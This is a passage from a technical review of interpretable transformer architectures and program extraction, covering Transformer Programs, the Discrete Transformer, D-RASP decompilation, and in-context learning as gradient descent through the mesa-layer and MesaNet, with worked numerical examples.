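Friedman and colleagues studied how one program sorts by setting breakpoints in an ordinary Python debugger and stepping through a test example. They found a pair of heads in successive layers that carry a token from early in the input to late positions, and a token from late in the input to early positions. In a smaller sorting program of about 300 lines, one head checks whether the input contains a 1 or a 4. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 near the start, and finding a 4 makes it more likely to output 4 further on. These rules of thumb work often enough on short sequences, but they are very different from the sorting methods that people write.

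Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, tested how much such code helps. They trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks and counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was. Their best program for ranking tokens by frequency got 82.9 per cent of tokens right, but only 16.5 per cent of complete answers.

Their best counting program made no mistakes on the test set, but a solver searching for counterexamples found that the program answered 6 at every position when given seven 4s. The code showed that the program correctly counted seven, but the classifier had no label for 7 because no training example had needed one. After Lee and colleagues added examples with counts of six and seven and retrained, all five new models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens. The missing label was only part of the problem,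 though. A separately trained model had failed on 42 inputs, and in 36 of them the largest count was six, which already had a label.

Lee and colleagues had less success with frequency ranking. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should output 4, 3, 1, but it output 4, 4, 1. They traced the error in the second position to one correct count of the 4s. Before that count was included, the classifier scored 3 slightly above 4, at 15.89 to 15.80. The count then lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45. This explains the mistake, but they did not recover the full algorithm the program uses to rank tokens. The program has 96 heads and MLPs and 2,145 lines of code.

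The guarantee that the Python code matches the network is also limited, because it holds only once each choice is all-or-nothing. At one point in training on addition, a network that still blended its options got 90.5 per cent of sums right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2 per cent. Training to the end of the annealing schedule brought the program's accuracy to 56.1 per cent. The blended network had apparently found a good solution that depended on mixing variables, which the final program cannot do.

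### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, presented at ICLR, tried to make these networks easier to train and more expressive. They made three changes:

1. As the temperature falls, training shifts from softmax to sparsemax, a similar function that can give unlikely options a weight of exactly zero.
2. A head can blend its all-or-nothing matching with graded scores, and a small network sets the proportions according to how uncertain the match is.
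3. Counting heads also receive information about position.

Accuracy rose from 66.8 to 91.8 per cent on counting tokens that occur equally often, and from 76.4 to 80.8 per cent on frequency ranking. It changed by less than 0.3 points on the other six tasks. The gain on the counting task depends on a weak baseline, since Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4 per cent with the original method. Longer inputs remained difficult, with accuracy on string reversal falling from 99.99 to 83.1 per cent when the maximum length doubled to 16, and to 59.4 per cent when the vocabulary doubled too.

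The programs became shorter. For frequency ranking, the count fell from 1,334 lines to 894, and for classifying questions from 5,520 to 827, with a loss of 0.6 points of accuracy. Lai-Dang and colleagues count only active rules and operations, so these figures are not comparable with the line counts from 2023. A shorter program may not be more informative. The code they print for two heads contains only matching rules, so a reader cannot see how much the graded scores contributed.

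Lee and colleagues also tried the method on frequency ranking. In their own implementation, average token accuracy over five runs was 65.0 per cent, against 81.8 per cent for the original Transformer Programs. They tested only one size of network, but the result suggests the improvement depends on details of the set-up.

### The Discrete Transformer

A program made of lookup tables becomes very long when it has to do arithmetic. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) introduces the Discrete Transformer, which is designed to let researchers recover formulas instead. It keeps the separate variables of Transformer Programs, but each variable is a single real number.

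Each attention head compares one variable with another across positions, picks one position and copies a number from it unchanged. All nonlinear arithmetic happens in sub-MLPs, tiny networks that each read two variables and output one number. At the end, the network adds up its variables with learned weights. Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1, using the same shift from softmax to sparsemax as Adaptive Transformer Programs. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues tracked, the error fell slightly before the choice of variables settled.

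They then convert the network to code in stages:

1. They test each head against two hypotheses. One is that it copies from a fixed distance back, so its attention should concentrate on a single offset. The other is that it picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window, so its choices should agree with the true maximum or minimum.
2. For each sub-MLP, they record inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. Their tool, PySR, generates formulas and improves them by a process modelled on evolution.
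3. They work backwards from the output, drop variables with negligible weights and substitute the recovered operations until only the input tokens remain.

One task is to output 1 if the last two bits differ and 0 otherwise. If a is the current bit and b the previous one, a head fetches b and a sub-MLP computes

v = 3.57(a − 0.41)(b − 0.41) − 0.61

After two heads that fetched the same bit are merged, the output is −0.56v + 0.17a + 0.17b. Multiplying this out gives almost exactly a + b − 2ab, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

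### Success rates and the comparison with MIPS

The comparison method was MIPS, which Michaud and others introduced in 2024. It analyses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, by approximating their internal states with whole numbers and then searching for formulas. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, programs from the Discrete Transformer were perfectly accurate on 20, and those from MIPS on 21. The failures were:

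| Task | Discrete Transformer accuracy | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a binary number by 3 | 0.67 | failed |
| Simulating magnetic dynamics | 0.02 | failed |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 0.98 | failed |
| Adding binary numbers | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as moving averages and a damped oscillator, with typical errors below 0.01. MIPS cannot represent such values.

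On the shared tasks, a method that works on networks after training did at least as well as one that needs a special architecture. However, the comparison is between different kinds of network, and Zhang and colleagues took the MIPS results from the original MIPS paper. They also left out tasks whose rules PySR could not express with its usual operators.

On the three small tasks studied more closely, all three training runs succeeded once a network had the parts the task required. For example, adding the last two numbers needs one head, and comparing two bits needs a head and a sub-MLP. Extra parts mostly made the code longer. A network with four heads and four sub-MLPs in each of four layers produced a 96-line program for simulating a spring, but a penalty on the output weights cut it to 34 lines.

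A program can score perfectly without being general. The program for a running total adds the previous total to the number nine places back. That number is the next one to add only because every training example has ten inputs followed by ten outputs. The program would fail on lists of any other length, but this flaw is easy to see in the code.

### A formula can fit without being the network's computation

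Symbolic regression produces shorter code, but that code corresponds less directly to the network. The Python version of a Transformer Program lists every entry of its lookup tables, whereas PySR searches for any formula that fits the recorded inputs and outputs.

The program that Zhang and colleagues extracted for the AND of two bits includes a line that divides by the second bit minus 0.52. For the four possible pairs of bits, the program gives the correct answers to within about 0.003. But if the second input were 0.52, the formula would divide by zero, while a sub-MLP gives a finite output for any finite input. The regression tool introduced the division. Many other formulas, including the product of the two bits, also fit the four data points.

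For tasks with only two possible input values, the recovered formulas therefore match a sub-MLP's outputs on valid inputs, but may not match how it computes them. Continuous tasks give more data to rule out wrong formulas. For the two-valued tasks, a simple test would be to record the sub-MLP's response to values between 0 and 1.

### Removing the sub-MLPs changes the algorithm

Zhang and colleagues also removed every sub-MLP from a network and retrained it on the same task. To find the larger of the current number x and the previous number p, the network normally computes p + ReLU(x − p). If x is 5 and p is 3, this gives 3 + 2 = 5. If x is 2 and p is still 3, ReLU turns −1 into 0 and the answer is 3. The network could not do this calculation without sub-MLPs, but it still solved the task because a head learned to attend to the larger of the two numbers and copy it.

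In a second experiment, they restricted what the network could read. The spring task follows the rule

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

and the network normally learns it in this form. When they hid the two most recent outputs, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. Applying the original rule to yₜ₋₁ and substituting the result gives the same equation, so both programs produce the same sequence.

They present this as a way for scientists to steer a network towards the kind of formula they want. It also limits what we can learn from an extracted program. Both programs for the maximum describe their own networks well, but the designer's choice of parts determined which one training produced. Neither is evidence of how an ordinary transformer, with fewer restrictions on its heads and MLPs, would compute a maximum.

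Smaller design decisions matter in the same way. A two-layer network failed to learn the parity of three bits when each of its sub-MLPs read two variables, but succeeded when each could read three. The designer also chooses the list of hypotheses for heads. When Zhang and colleagues added a task of looking up a value by its key, they extended the list with a type of head that performs this lookup.

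Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer constrain the operations a model can use without prescribing the algorithm. Training can therefore produce rules of thumb where a person expected a sorting algorithm, but readers can see these rules in the code. LISTA and CRATE fix the sequence of steps in advance, so someone has to check whether the trained layers still carry them out. To learn what an ordinary transformer does on the same task, researchers have to extract a program from one trained without these restrictions, as those working with a language called D-RASP have tried to do.

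## Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

Tracr turns RASP programs into transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) train small GPT-2-style transformers in the usual way and then try to convert each one into a RASP program. Earlier attempts to recover RASP programs started from networks that Tracr had compiled. Those are easier targets because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains, they use only hard attention and contain only the parts the program needs.

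The work tests the conjecture that some transformers trained on short inputs also handle longer ones because they run short programs in RASP or one of its dialects. Transformers tend to generalize this way when the task has such a program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP, a dialect that works by counting and comparing, the most predictive account available. But nobody had extracted a program from an ordinary trained model to check whether the model runs one.

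### Rewriting the network as a program

Huang and colleagues convert each model to D-RASP (decompiled RASP), which keeps RASP's select and aggregate operations but uses the softmax attention of real transformers.

The conversion relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the input, the vector at position i is a token embedding eᵢ plus a position embedding pᵢ. If A is the product of a head's query and key matrices, the match score between positions i and j expands into four terms:

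(eᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀA(eⱼ + pⱼ) = eᵢᵀAeⱼ + eᵢᵀApⱼ + pᵢᵀAeⱼ + pᵢᵀApⱼ

The first term depends only on the two tokens, so its values fit in a table with one row and one column per token. For an alphabet of 26 letters, the table is 26 by 26, whether the model's vectors have 16 numbers or 256. A large value in row q and column u increases the attention from a q to a u. The other three terms give similar tables involving positions. The head's output becomes two new variables, a weighted average of tokens and a weighted average of positions, and the next layer's scores expand in the same way. An MLP becomes a function of all the variables at its position.

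Layer normalisation complicates the extraction because it subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the size of each term depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues prove that the D-RASP program computes exactly what the transformer computes, assuming that a constant can replace the division. In practice, they learn the constants and then test whether the model behaves as before.

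The full program becomes far too long to read as the model grows. A model with one layer and one head gives 13 lines. With four heads, and each MLP split into a separate function for every input, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The number of lines grows even faster, because every head compares every pair of variables. One layer then gives 56 lines, and four layers give 16,201,616.

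### Pruning and the 90 per cent threshold

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues train a gate for each connection. The training loss rewards closing gates and penalises changes in the model's output probabilities. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the information that passed through it. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then expand only what is left into separate variables and prune again, so they never write out all 16 million lines.

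Next they try to replace each remaining table with a simple one from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position", and each MLP with a simple function, such as keeping only the largest entry. In the published programs, this worked for 34 per cent of select operations, 30 per cent of the projections that produce output scores, and 19 per cent of MLPs. For the rest, a person has to read a heat map of the table or look at sample inputs and outputs of the MLP.

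A program counts as faithful if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, it makes the same predictions as the model at every position scored during training.

For finding the most frequent letter, both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program shrink to the same three lines. These lines average all the tokens with equal weight, copy each letter's share to that letter's output score, and apply softmax. Huang and colleagues use the input o b r o on their conference slides. With a marker at each end, the input has six tokens, so o has a share of 2/6, b and r have 1/6 each, and the program outputs o.

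### A program that counts brackets

A slightly longer program comes from a one-layer model trained on strings of brackets nested at most four deep. At each step, the model has to list every symbol that may come next. The program has four lines:

1. Average the tokens so far, with equal attention to every position.
2. Apply an MLP to the result.
3. Use the MLP's outputs as the scores for the next symbol.
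4. Allow every symbol with a positive score.

The first line gives the share of each symbol, including the marker at the start of the string:

| Input so far | Start marker | Opening | Closing | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | opening, end |
| ( | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | opening, closing |
| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | closing |
| (() | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | opening, closing |
| (()) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | opening, end |

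The start marker occurs exactly once, so dividing the other shares by its share converts them back into counts. The MLP allows an opening bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the start marker's share. It allows a closing bracket if the share of opening brackets is larger, and the end of the string if the two shares are equal.

Nearly all of the algorithm is in the second line, which is still an MLP. No library function matched the MLP, so Huang and colleagues inferred its rule from its responses to sample inputs. The rule is correct for strings of any length, but the model got only 98.3 per cent of strings with 101 to 150 symbols right, so the rule can't describe the model exactly. The formulas that symbolic regression found for the Discrete Transformer had the same weakness.

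### Which models decompiled

The models had one, two or four layers and vectors of 16 to 256 numbers. Huang and colleagues trained them on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), using inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. A model counts as generalising if it gets at least 90 per cent of answers completely right on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

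On the algorithmic tasks, all 13 models that generalised were successfully decompiled, and none of the other 18 were, although ten of those 18 were earlier checkpoints from two of the successful training runs. No model generalised on addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, or parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even), which is a well-known failure case for transformers.

Of the 17 formal languages, 14 had a model that generalised, and nine of those models decompiled into programs. The other three languages had no model that generalised and none that decompiled. Some of the nine programs are trivial. Three use no attention, and the one for strings made only of 1s is a constant.

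In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) writes that models which do not generalise cannot be decompiled. A further experiment in the paper, with ten random seeds for each of eight tasks, is less tidy:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved bit majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
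| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Reverse, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |

At least three runs decompiled without generalising, and at least three generalised without decompiling. The correlation is strong, but neither property guarantees the other.

Some of the published programs are also less faithful than the threshold suggests, because Huang and colleagues apply it before the last simplifications. Replacing learned operations with library ones lowered one interleaved-majority program's match from 92 to 80 per cent, and one counting program's from 94 to 86 per cent.

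### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues count failure on a model that doesn't generalise as a finding, since such a model probably has no short program to extract. But extraction may fail only because these models behave erratically on long inputs, which no short program could reproduce. To test this, they took six models that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest inputs, and required the program to match the model only up to 50 tokens. Three of the models could then be decompiled. The other three matched almost none of their original outputs once constants replaced the division in layer normalisation. Erratic behaviour on long inputs therefore explains some of the failures but not all.

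The results are harder to interpret for the five formal languages on which a model generalised but did not decompile. One was bracket strings nested up to three deep. A short program for this task certainly exists, because the program for depth four would work with a different threshold. The model made no mistakes on the test strings, but extraction failed because the model needed its layer normalisation. It may run much the same algorithm as the short program, with normalisation carrying out part of the computation, or it may do something else.

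Another of the five was the set of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Theory suggests an explanation in this case, because C-RASP cannot express the language. The model was still right on every test string, perhaps because Huang and colleagues did not design the strings to be especially hard.

A failed extraction can't show that a model has no readable algorithm, because the method can also fail due to layer normalisation, an MLP that can't be split, or a search that missed a small program.

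Even a successful extraction describes only one model at one point in training. For example, on the task of copying strings without repeated pairs, a checkpoint at step 3,300 used two attention patterns, one to match the current token and one to match the token before it. With further training, the model switched to an MLP that encodes three tokens jointly, though its accuracy hardly changed.

### Python programs for single attention heads

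D-RASP needs the type of position embeddings used in GPT-2 and has only worked on models trained for a single task. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied full language models but tried to explain much less of each one. They had a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, write a Python function for each of the 1,664 attention heads in BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. Each function takes a sentence and predicts where the head will attend.

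The prompt lists some of the head's strongest attention weights on sentences from simple children's stories. The language model writes a function, receives that function's best and worst predictions, and revises it once. The whole library cost about $150.

Hayes and colleagues score a function by comparing its attention weights with the head's real ones on new sentences. For each pair of tokens, they take the smaller and the larger of the two weights, then divide the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the current one, a function that puts all its attention on the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent.

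In the main text, the best function for each head scored an average of 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 for TinyLlama and 79 for Llama-3B. An appendix gives 61 per cent for GPT-2 and 67 for TinyLlama, and the paper does not explain the difference. For 96 per cent of GPT-2's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's, a function written for another head fitted better than the one written for that head. The functions written for the heads themselves averaged 46 per cent for GPT-2 and 28 for TinyLlama. Many heads attend mainly to the first token, so a few generic functions fit a large number of them.

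Hayes and colleagues then replaced the computed attention in the running models with the functions, starting with the best-fitting heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by as little as 16 per cent on average. Replacing only 5 to 10 per cent of heads with functions from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000 per cent.

Switching the same heads off is a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this raised perplexity more than replacing them with functions did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or switched off. On multiple-choice questions, the models' performance held up with functions in place of 30 to 40 per cent of their heads, which Hayes and colleagues take to mean that the functions almost completely capture what those heads do. But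 GPT-2 did about as well with up to half of its heads switched off, and TinyLlama with up to a third, so for these two models the test mostly shows that the heads weren't needed for the questions.

The functions predict only where a head attends. The original weights still determine what it copies, and the MLPs are unchanged. Some of the functions can call spaCy, a library that labels the grammar of a sentence. A function that uses spaCy to find a verb's subject may predict the head's attention well, but it doesn't explain how the network finds the subject.

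### Cores shared across training runs

Different seeds can give different programs, so one might instead look for what all the trained models share. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) searches for a small subspace of a layer's activations that is both necessary and sufficient for a task, as a complete circuit is.

To find this core, Schiffman collects the activations for many inputs in a matrix H and the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those activations in a matrix J. The leading singular vectors of HJᵀ give directions in which the activations vary a lot and to which the outputs are sensitive.

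The first test used three one-layer transformers trained from different seeds on a Markov chain, a random sequence drawn from four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each model had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. The cores lay at angles of 75 to 90 degrees to one another, but after a linear change of coordinates their contents correlated at about 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the core's next state from its current one. The matrix's eigenvalues matched the chain's, excluding the eigenvalue of 1 that every chain has.

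This match is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, a two-state chain that keeps its current state with probability 0.8 has eigenvalues 1 and 0.6. If we label the states +1 and −1, the expected next label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the current one, so the fitted number is 0.6 whatever the network does. Similarly, any three numbers that identify which of four symbols came last would usually give the right eigenvalues. The fit therefore shows that the core records the current symbol, but not that the network uses it to compute transitions. Removing the core reduced accuracy to chance, which is the evidence that the network uses it.

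Unlike D-RASP, the method also works on large models. In six language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, Schiffman found a single direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the activations along this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The positions of sentences along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

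A harder task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A core at the last token was sufficient, but removing it had little effect on performance. Schiffman had to add a second core, at the repeated name, to find one that was also necessary. The two cores together have 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model.

A core locates the information a model uses for a task, but someone still has to choose the task and work out the steps the model follows. Schiffman acknowledges that necessity, sufficiency and control are "an incomplete vocabulary for describing mechanism".

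### Extraction compared with built-in programs

Friedman and colleagues justified Transformer Programs partly by arguing that post-hoc analysis takes a lot of manual work and still gives incomplete descriptions. The first objection is somewhat weaker now that software does most of the extraction, but the second still holds. Once a Transformer Program's choices are all-or-nothing, it computes the same thing as its Python code on every input. A D-RASP program may disagree with its model on up to a tenth of random inputs, or more after the last simplifications.

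The extracted programs can be easier to understand, though. A person can describe the D-RASP program's method for sorting in a sentence, which nobody managed for the rules of thumb in the Transformer Program. Each number attends to the smallest number larger than itself, so from 10, 15, 4, 9 the model writes 4, then 9, 10 and 15. The D-RASP program also has only five lines, far fewer than the Transformer Program, but the line counts aren't comparable because one line contains a table with more than 22,000 entries and another is an MLP.

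Extraction also doesn't reduce performance, because it leaves the original model unchanged. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained to reverse lists on inputs of up to 50 tokens was 99 per cent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. A two-layer Transformer Program got most tokens wrong even on strings of up to 16 tokens. However, the ordinary model had an easier version of the task. Its lists had no repeats, and it wrote the answer one token at a time, while a Transformer Program has to fill in every position at once.

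For tasks as small as these, the results weaken the case for building programs into transformers. If ordinary transformers already contain short programs, there is little reason to accept the limits of a special architecture. Someone who wants a readable sorting network could train a few ordinary ones and keep one that can be decompiled.

The main reply is that extraction is unreliable. Only one of the ten counting models was successfully decompiled, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could ever be reduced to a short program. They think it might contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they leave that to future work. The methods that work on language models explain much less than an extracted program would.

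Extraction also tends to fail on the models whose mistakes most need explaining. Huang and colleagues could extract programs from three of the six models that failed on long inputs, but only by ignoring those inputs, so the programs don't reproduce the models' mistakes and can't explain them. By contrast, a Transformer Program converts to code whether or not it is correct, which let Lee and colleagues trace a counting error to a missing label.

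## In-context learning: a built-in solver, probed gradient descent and enforced symmetry

A network that sorts lists or counts brackets applies the same rule to every input, but during in-context learning the rule depends on the examples in the input. Researchers therefore look for a learning algorithm. They have searched for one in ordinary transformers, built one into the attention layer, and found one by constraining only a network's symmetries.

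*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced a simple test. Each prompt lists pairs (x, y) in which y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, followed by a query x without its y. The weights are drawn at random for each prompt, so memorising them doesn't help. The data contain no noise, so least squares is the best possible method and gives researchers an exact standard for comparison.

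### One gradient step as attention

The smallest useful prompt has single numbers as inputs: x = 1 and 2, y = 2 and 4, and a query of 3. The model to fit is y = wx, and the loss is

½ Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0 the slope of this loss is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves w to 1, which predicts 3 for the query. Least squares gives the minimum directly, w = Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ² = 10/5 = 2, which predicts 6.

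Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can take this gradient step if it leaves out the softmax. In linear attention, as this version is known, a head adds up the values after multiplying each by its raw match score. Suppose that each token holds one pair, with x as the key and y as the value, and that the output matrix multiplies by 0.1. The output at the query is then

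0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

The layer computes the prediction that the updated w would give directly from the examples, without computing w explicitly. Softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and before any rescaling the head would output a weighted average of the two values, about 3.9.

More layers can take more steps. The same layer also subtracts the new w's prediction from each example's y, so 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer uses these remainders to add 1.5 to the prediction, and a third adds 0.75. The predictions after the three layers are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and the error halves each time, as it did for ISTA with a step size of 0.5.

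A step size of 0.2 would reach 6 in one step, but only because Σxᵢ² is 5 for this prompt. On a prompt with x = 1 and 3, y = 2 and 6, and the same query, that step size gives a prediction of 12, although the correct answer is still 6. The layer uses the same weights for every prompt, so training has to produce a single step size that works well on average.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that standard transformer layers can also take a gradient step on one example. In a second construction, the layers add one example at a time and update the exact solution to least squares with a penalty on large weights.

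### Trained networks compared with gradient descent

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples. They compared it with their construction, which used the step size that gave the lowest average loss. On 10,000 new problems, the two made nearly the same predictions. The derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query, which for a linear model are the fitted weights, also agreed. Both became less accurate in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training.

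The best evidence came from the trained layer's matrices, which looked like the constructed ones after simple rescaling. A layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss as either. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step on this kind of problem. Training had therefore found the best solution available to a network this small, though a deeper network has more options.

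Networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald's team could match them only with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs in each layer:

x_next = (I − γXXᵀ)x

The columns of X are the example inputs, so XXᵀ measures how much the inputs vary in each direction, and the update shrinks them most in the directions where they vary most. If the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 9 in another, setting γ to 0.05 reduces the ratio of the two curvatures from 9 to about 3, so a single step size suits both directions better.

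For the five-layer network, the researchers tuned a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in total, after which the constructed network's outputs matched the trained network's almost perfectly. But mixing the two networks' weights raised the loss here, so the evidence for this network comes from its outputs. The match was also weaker in networks with softmax and layer normalisation.

Akyürek and colleagues trained an ordinary 16-layer transformer on problems with eight inputs. Its predictions were close to those of least squares, and much further from those of one gradient step or one pass of gradient descent through the examples. The textbook method that fitted best depended on the network's depth and the noise in the data. Enough gradient steps also lead to the least-squares answer (in the small example, ten steps of size 0.1 predict 5.994), so outputs alone cannot show whether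 a deep network took many small steps or used a direct formula.

To learn more about the network's method, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on its activations. Non-linear probes could recover the fitted weights from the late layers, along with moment matrices, which are sums of products like the 10 and the 5 in the example. But any method that fits a linear model could produce those quantities, and a non-linear probe might do some of the arithmetic itself. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

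Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, designed a more specific probe. They trained transformers to predict the next observation from a system in which each observation is a fixed matrix times the one before. Their theory was that the network fits that matrix by least squares, and that on the way it computes

(SSᵀ + rI)⁻¹s

where S holds the past observations, s is the current one and r is a small penalty. A network that predicted in some other way would have little reason to compute this vector. Linear probes recovered it more and more accurately in deeper layers and with longer inputs. An ordinary seven-layer transformer also had almost the same error as seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm's constants to predict well, not to imitate the network, which makes the agreement more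 convincing than the fit of GD++ in the earlier paper.

A formula that fits can still be difficult for people to understand. The team compressed each head of a six-layer network with linear attention from 3,200 parameters to 16 with almost no change in its behaviour, but found the resulting expression hard to interpret as an optimisation method.

Their account also explains a mistake the trained networks make on regression prompts. The first layer pairs every token with the next one, which is right for a sequence of observations but wrong for a list of separate examples. Given the prompt 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, a network of this kind would learn from the pairs 1→2 and 2→4, but also from 2→2 and 4→3. Least squares on all four pairs gives w = 1.04 and predicts 3.12 instead of 6. When the team gave their trained networks regression prompts, the error rose briefly after the first few examples before it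 fell. Least squares with the same faulty pairing produced the same rise. This match is useful evidence for the account because few algorithms would make this particular mistake, even though any good one would give the right answers.

### A similarity score that untrained networks can match

Dai and others argued in 2023 that a language model learns from the examples in its prompt by doing something close to fine-tuning itself, which means adjusting its own weights by gradient descent. This is a much bigger claim than the one from the regression experiments, where gradient descent adjusts a small linear model inside the activations rather than the whole language model.

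Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the evidence using the same kind of model, with 1.3 billion parameters. One measure takes an attention layer's output when the prompt contains no examples, and compares how it changes when examples are added to the prompt with how it changes when the model is fine-tuned on them. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

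Dai's team had rescaled every output to length 1 before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is (1, 0, 0), examples in the prompt add (0, 1.73, 0), and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 1.73). The two changes are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0. Rescaling halves the first coordinate of both new outputs, so both changes now include the same decrease and their similarity rises to 0.25. Without the rescaling, the average similarity over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

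Deutch's team then computed the scores for networks that had never learned anything from text. They also corrected a second measure, based on attention scores, so that it too compared changes. The averages over the five datasets with results for every network are:

| Network | Change in attention output | Change in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, with trained embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
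| Entirely random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

A random network cannot learn from examples in its prompt, so the trained network's score of 0.09 on the first measure is no evidence that it learns from them by gradient descent. On the second measure, however, the trained network does score higher than the random one on average, though not on every dataset.

Another difference is that fine-tuning adjusts an early layer using information from the layers after it, whereas when a model reads a prompt, an early layer can depend only on the layers before it. Deutch and colleagues tried a form of gradient descent that respects this order. It raised the average scores from 0.102 to 0.167 and from 0.267 to 0.336, which are still low, and they could not rule out that its larger updates caused the improvement. They conclude that there is little evidence for the claim about language models, but they don't extend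 this conclusion to the regression results, which concern a different gradient.

### The mesa-layer

If transformers spend several layers approximating least squares, a designer could save those layers by building the solver in. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed this in the 2023 paper and called the result the mesa-layer, after "mesa-optimiser", a term for an optimisation process that arises inside a trained network. Each head treats its keys as inputs and its values as targets. It finds the matrix Φ that minimises

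½ Σ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + (r/2)‖Φ‖²

and outputs Φq, where q is the query and training sets the penalty r.

In the small example, Φ = 10/(5 + r). The head predicts 6 with no penalty, 5 with r = 1, and 3 with r = 5, which matches the gradient step of 0.1. The two methods differ on the other prompt, x = 1 and 3 with y = 2 and 6, where the penalised solution with r = 5 predicts 4 and the gradient step predicts 6. If r is very large, the sum of squared keys has little effect, and the layer behaves like linear attention with a small step size.

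The team also used the layer to test their account that ordinary transformers approximate least squares. If they do, a network with an exact solver should do at least as well with fewer layers. The team built a two-layer network with one softmax attention layer, to pair up the tokens, and one mesa-layer. It did best of the models they tried on their synthetic tasks, and ordinary transformers came closer to its performance as they got deeper. The result fits their account, but an exact least-squares solver would be hard to beat on such data regardless of how ordinary transformers work.

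### MesaNet's solver in a language model

The first mesa-layer updated its solution one token at a time, which made training slow. It also became numerically unstable if it gradually forgot old tokens, which is necessary in language models of this type. A language model with about 400 million parameters trained roughly ten times more slowly with this layer than with the newer version, and predicted text much less well.

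Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MESANET*, solved both problems. Each head keeps two running totals, which it updates at every token:

G_next = γG + βvkᵀ

H_next = γH + βkkᵀ

The numbers γ and β lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token. A small γ makes the head forget old pairs, and a small β gives the new pair little influence. With both set to 1, the small example gives G = 10 and H = 5. The head then solves

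(H + Λ)q* = q

where Λ is a learned penalty, and outputs Gq*. Without a penalty, q* is 3/5 and the output is 6.

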